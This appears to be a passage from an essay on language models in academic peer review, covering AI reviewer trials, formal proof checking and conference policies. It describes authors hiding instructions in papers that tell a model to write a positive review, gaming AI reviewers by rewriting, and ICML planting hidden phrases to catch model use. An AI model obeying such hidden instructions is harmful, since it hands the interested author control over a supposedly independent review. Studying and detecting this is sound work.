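In peer review, authors can also learn to exploit the errors that reviewers share, a problem that courts mostly avoid. Baumann and colleagues gave a model the 60 papers along with an AI review of each, and told it to rewrite the text without running any new experiments. This cost about 25 cents a paper. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models, the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a ten-point scale. The changes were mostly stylistic, with more cautious phrases such as "suggests" and more emphatic words such as "robust", but some added interpretations that the results did not support.

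A clearer paper may deserve a slightly higher score, so part of the rise could be legitimate. The same simple method also worked on AI reviewers from two companies, which is more serious. An author who learns to please a popular model may gain with every reviewer who relies on it, whereas learning to please one human reviewer helps little with the next. The rewritten papers also became more like one another, so authors who wanted good scores from AI reviewers would gradually make the literature more uniform.

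Some authors have hidden instructions in their papers, invisible to human readers, for a model to write a positive review. A reviewer who uploads such a paper and trusts the answer is no longer independent in the sense that matters in peer review, because the author, who has a stake in the decision, has influenced the opinion. The reviewer may have no connection with the author and not know about the influence. Rewriting a paper to suit a model is a milder form of this and does not break any current conference's rules.

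### What AI reviews can add

The best reply to the argument is that overworked reviewers miss a lot. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted a flaw into a paper for a major machine-learning conference, and only one of 79 human reviews caught it. GPT-4, by now an old model, could find some flaws of this kind. When all the reviewers miss a flaw because they are short of time, the independence of their errors does not help them catch it. A model that reads every line of every paper could help all of them.

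Thakkar and colleagues tested a system at ICLR 2025 that checked each new review for vague criticisms, questions that the paper had already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It sent suggestions privately to the reviewer, who could ignore them. One reviewer had asked how a paper's method performed on Llama, a family of models from Meta. After feedback that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

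Thakkar and colleagues randomly chose about half of the conference's reviews to receive this feedback. Of the reviewers who received it, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs, though the pairs came from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with feedback on their reviews and 30.8% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

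The system's designers kept it from suggesting new ideas, so it could not point out flaws that reviewers had missed. But it also could not put the same criticism into many reviews, and reviewers still formed their own opinions. Because of this design, the trial cannot show what happens when models suggest criticisms themselves.

AAAI, a large general AI conference, took a different approach for 2026 by giving each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one AI review, clearly labelled and without a score, alongside at least two human reviews. The system examined each paper in stages, could run code to test the mathematics, and then criticised its own draft. Generating all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar a paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that received 5,834 responses from authors and committee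 members. On average, respondents rated the AI reviews higher than human ones for finding technical errors and raising new points, but lower for keeping minor issues in proportion.

Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. The respondents were self-selected, and their answers don't establish that the concerns were correct. Still, this is the pattern one would hope for from a reviewer whose errors are partly independent of the other reviewers' errors.

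Authors in a smaller study were even more positive. In *To Trust or Not to Trust*, Leblanc and Picek (2026) added a labelled ChatGPT review to the human reviews at two small computer science venues and got 56 usable responses. About 80% said the AI review raised issues no human reviewer had mentioned. At AAAI, only 34% of authors agreed that the AI review raised important points the human reviewers had omitted. Much of the gap may be due to the word "important", since any long review will mention something new.

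Authors who received the model's reviews in Leblanc and Picek's study also complained that it applied the wrong standards. One venue published short reports from a competition, and the reviews criticised them for falling short of full journal articles. The researchers had found the model's first reviews too kind, so they added the instruction "Act more like a Reviewer 2", academics' name for a harsh referee. Some authors then found the reviews too strict. An editor can allow for such errors in one review labelled as the model's, but is likely to believe three reviewers who make the same criticism after each privately consulting a model.

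A labelled AI review adds most when human reviewers write their own reviews before seeing it. At AAAI, 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. A conference could withhold the AI review until the human reviews are submitted, as Everett and colleagues did with one group of doctors, and then let the reviewers revise.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI is not a peer, so it can't do peer review*, argues that a peer is someone who takes part in the same debates in the field and whom the author can question and persuade. A sycophantic model may be too easy to persuade. But this is an argument against replacing human reviewers, and adding a labelled AI review leaves authors with as many human peers to persuade as before.

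### Claims that a computer can check

For some claims, editors need much less expert opinion. In mathematics, an author can write a proof in a formal language, and a program such as Lean can check that every step applies a stated rule. This catches gaps that a human referee might miss, such as one hidden in a line that begins "clearly". In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how closely computers can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems, with a formal version for Lean, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). In December, Anthropic published a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in analysis, and a formal version of it also passed computer proof checkers.

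Referees don't need to worry about making the same mistake when they check such a proof, because the checker works by rules unrelated to how a language model produces its answers. This holds even if a model wrote the proof or the referees use the same model. No other method of peer review provides such complete independence of error.

People still have to decide whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. If someone translates a definition wrongly, the proof checker will confirm a correct proof of a different theorem. Two referees who ask the same model whether the translation is faithful could make the same mistake. But reading a page of definitions is much easier than checking a hundred pages of argument, so a specialist could reasonably be expected to do it without help. People also have to judge whether a result is interesting, which is often what reviewers disagree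 about.

Most research offers no such proof. No program can confirm that a drug trial recruited the right patients, or that an economist chose a sensible comparison. But a reviewer can still rerun a paper's code, recalculate its statistics and confirm that its references exist. Baumann and colleagues think AI assistance may suit tasks like these because people can verify the output quickly, though they cite false alarm rates of up to 35% for tools that look for errors in papers. Reviewers who hand these checks to AI still make the judgments themselves, as the damages expert does when using a spreadsheet.

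### What the rules protect

Conferences and journals wrote many different rules for reviewers in 2025 and 2026, which are easier to understand when sorted by the kind of independence they protect. Kim and colleagues group the rules into four types, from a complete ban to rules that forbid no particular use and rely on disclosure and responsibility. The table also includes the ban on hidden instructions, which applies to authors.

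| Rule | Examples | What it protects, if people comply | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use of language models | ICML 2025, CVPR 2026, one of ICML 2026's two policies | Own opinion, autonomous judgment and independence of error | Habits that reviewers have already picked up from models |
| Help with wording only | *Nature*, *PNAS*, CHI | Own opinion and autonomous judgment, and most independence of error | Edits that shift the emphasis |
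| Help with understanding as well | NeurIPS 2025, ICML 2026's other policy | Own opinion and, mostly, autonomous judgment | Shared misreadings, and the same gaps in related work |
| Any use, with disclosure and responsibility | ICLR 2026, COLM 2026 | Own opinion, because the reviewer must answer for the review | Everything else, though editors can see a possible common source |
| No hidden instructions in papers | ICML 2026 | Independence from the party | Rewriting a paper to suit a model |

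Some rules protect only the confidentiality of unpublished work. *Nature* lets reviewers share a manuscript with an AI tool if the tool is secure and private, while the ACM, which runs CHI and other computing conferences, forbids sharing it at all. For 2026, NeurIPS told reviewers not to disclose submissions to "any unsanctioned LLMs". A reviewer can follow a confidentiality rule and still let a privately run model write the whole review.

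The more permissive of ICML's two policies comes closest to defining autonomous judgment. It forbids "delegation of judgement and critique", including asking a model for the paper's strengths and weaknesses or for questions to put to the authors. It also describes a suitable order of work, which follows the advice to form a view first. The reviewer may ask a model to explain the mathematics while reading, but writes the summary, strengths, weaknesses and overall judgment without a model, and only then uses one to polish the text.

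It gives weaker protection against shared errors. Under that policy, reviewers may also ask a model to find related work. Two reviewers who do so may both miss that the paper repeats an older result, much as both oil experts missed the lower forecasts.

The stricter policy gave authors the unusual right to insist on reviewers who had agreed not to use a model at all, and authors did so for 29% of the main papers. To enforce the ban, ICML added hidden instructions to each paper's file, a trick similar to one it forbids authors to use. The instructions told any model that read the file to include two particular phrases in the review. The phrases came from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer would almost never write both by chance, and a person checked every match.

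Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that the detection method caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed to the ban. Many of these reviewers had submitted papers whose consideration depended on their reviewing, and ICML rejected 497 papers connected with 398 of the reviewers. The organisers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at about one in 10,000. They acknowledged that the method was easy to evade and would mainly catch people who uploaded the paper and pasted in the answer.

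Those 795 reviews were about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, whereas 22.5% of the reviewers who answered the survey admitted breaking it. The rejections probably deterred the most careless copying, which does the most damage to independence of error, but a reviewer who restated a model's main criticisms in their own words would not have been caught. In the survey, reviewers who had broken either policy often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed.

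ICLR's disclosure rule, which covers any use of a language model, is easier to obey and gives editors more information. An editor who learns that two of three reviewers used a model to find weaknesses can give their agreement less weight and read the third review more closely. This works only if disclosure carries no penalty. Nesseler's reviewers could tick a box to disclose AI use, and if they did use AI, they evidently preferred not to tick it.

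Conferences are now running experiments that could show more directly whether reviewers who use the same model make the same criticisms. For 2026, NeurIPS designed a trial that randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work with no model, with open-ended help from one, or with more structured help. The trial records every question they ask and every answer, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which kind they are reading. If the organisers also count how often two assisted reviewers of the same paper raise the same points, and how often they miss the same ones, they will have the evidence that the ICML trial lacks.

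Until then, editors can protect the mix of opinions with fairly little effort. An editor who wants a theorist's view can ask the theorist to assess only the theory, which Nesseler regretted not having done. A vague or generic answer to a specific question is much easier to spot than a generic review. The editor can also ask at least one reviewer on each paper to work without a model. A simulation by O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, in *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, gives this some indirect support. It modelled researchers searching for better methods, with or without advice from an AI. When AI use was heavy, the community in which only half the members had access to the AI did best. Reviewing is a different task, but a mixed panel would also include somebody who could notice what the model had missed.
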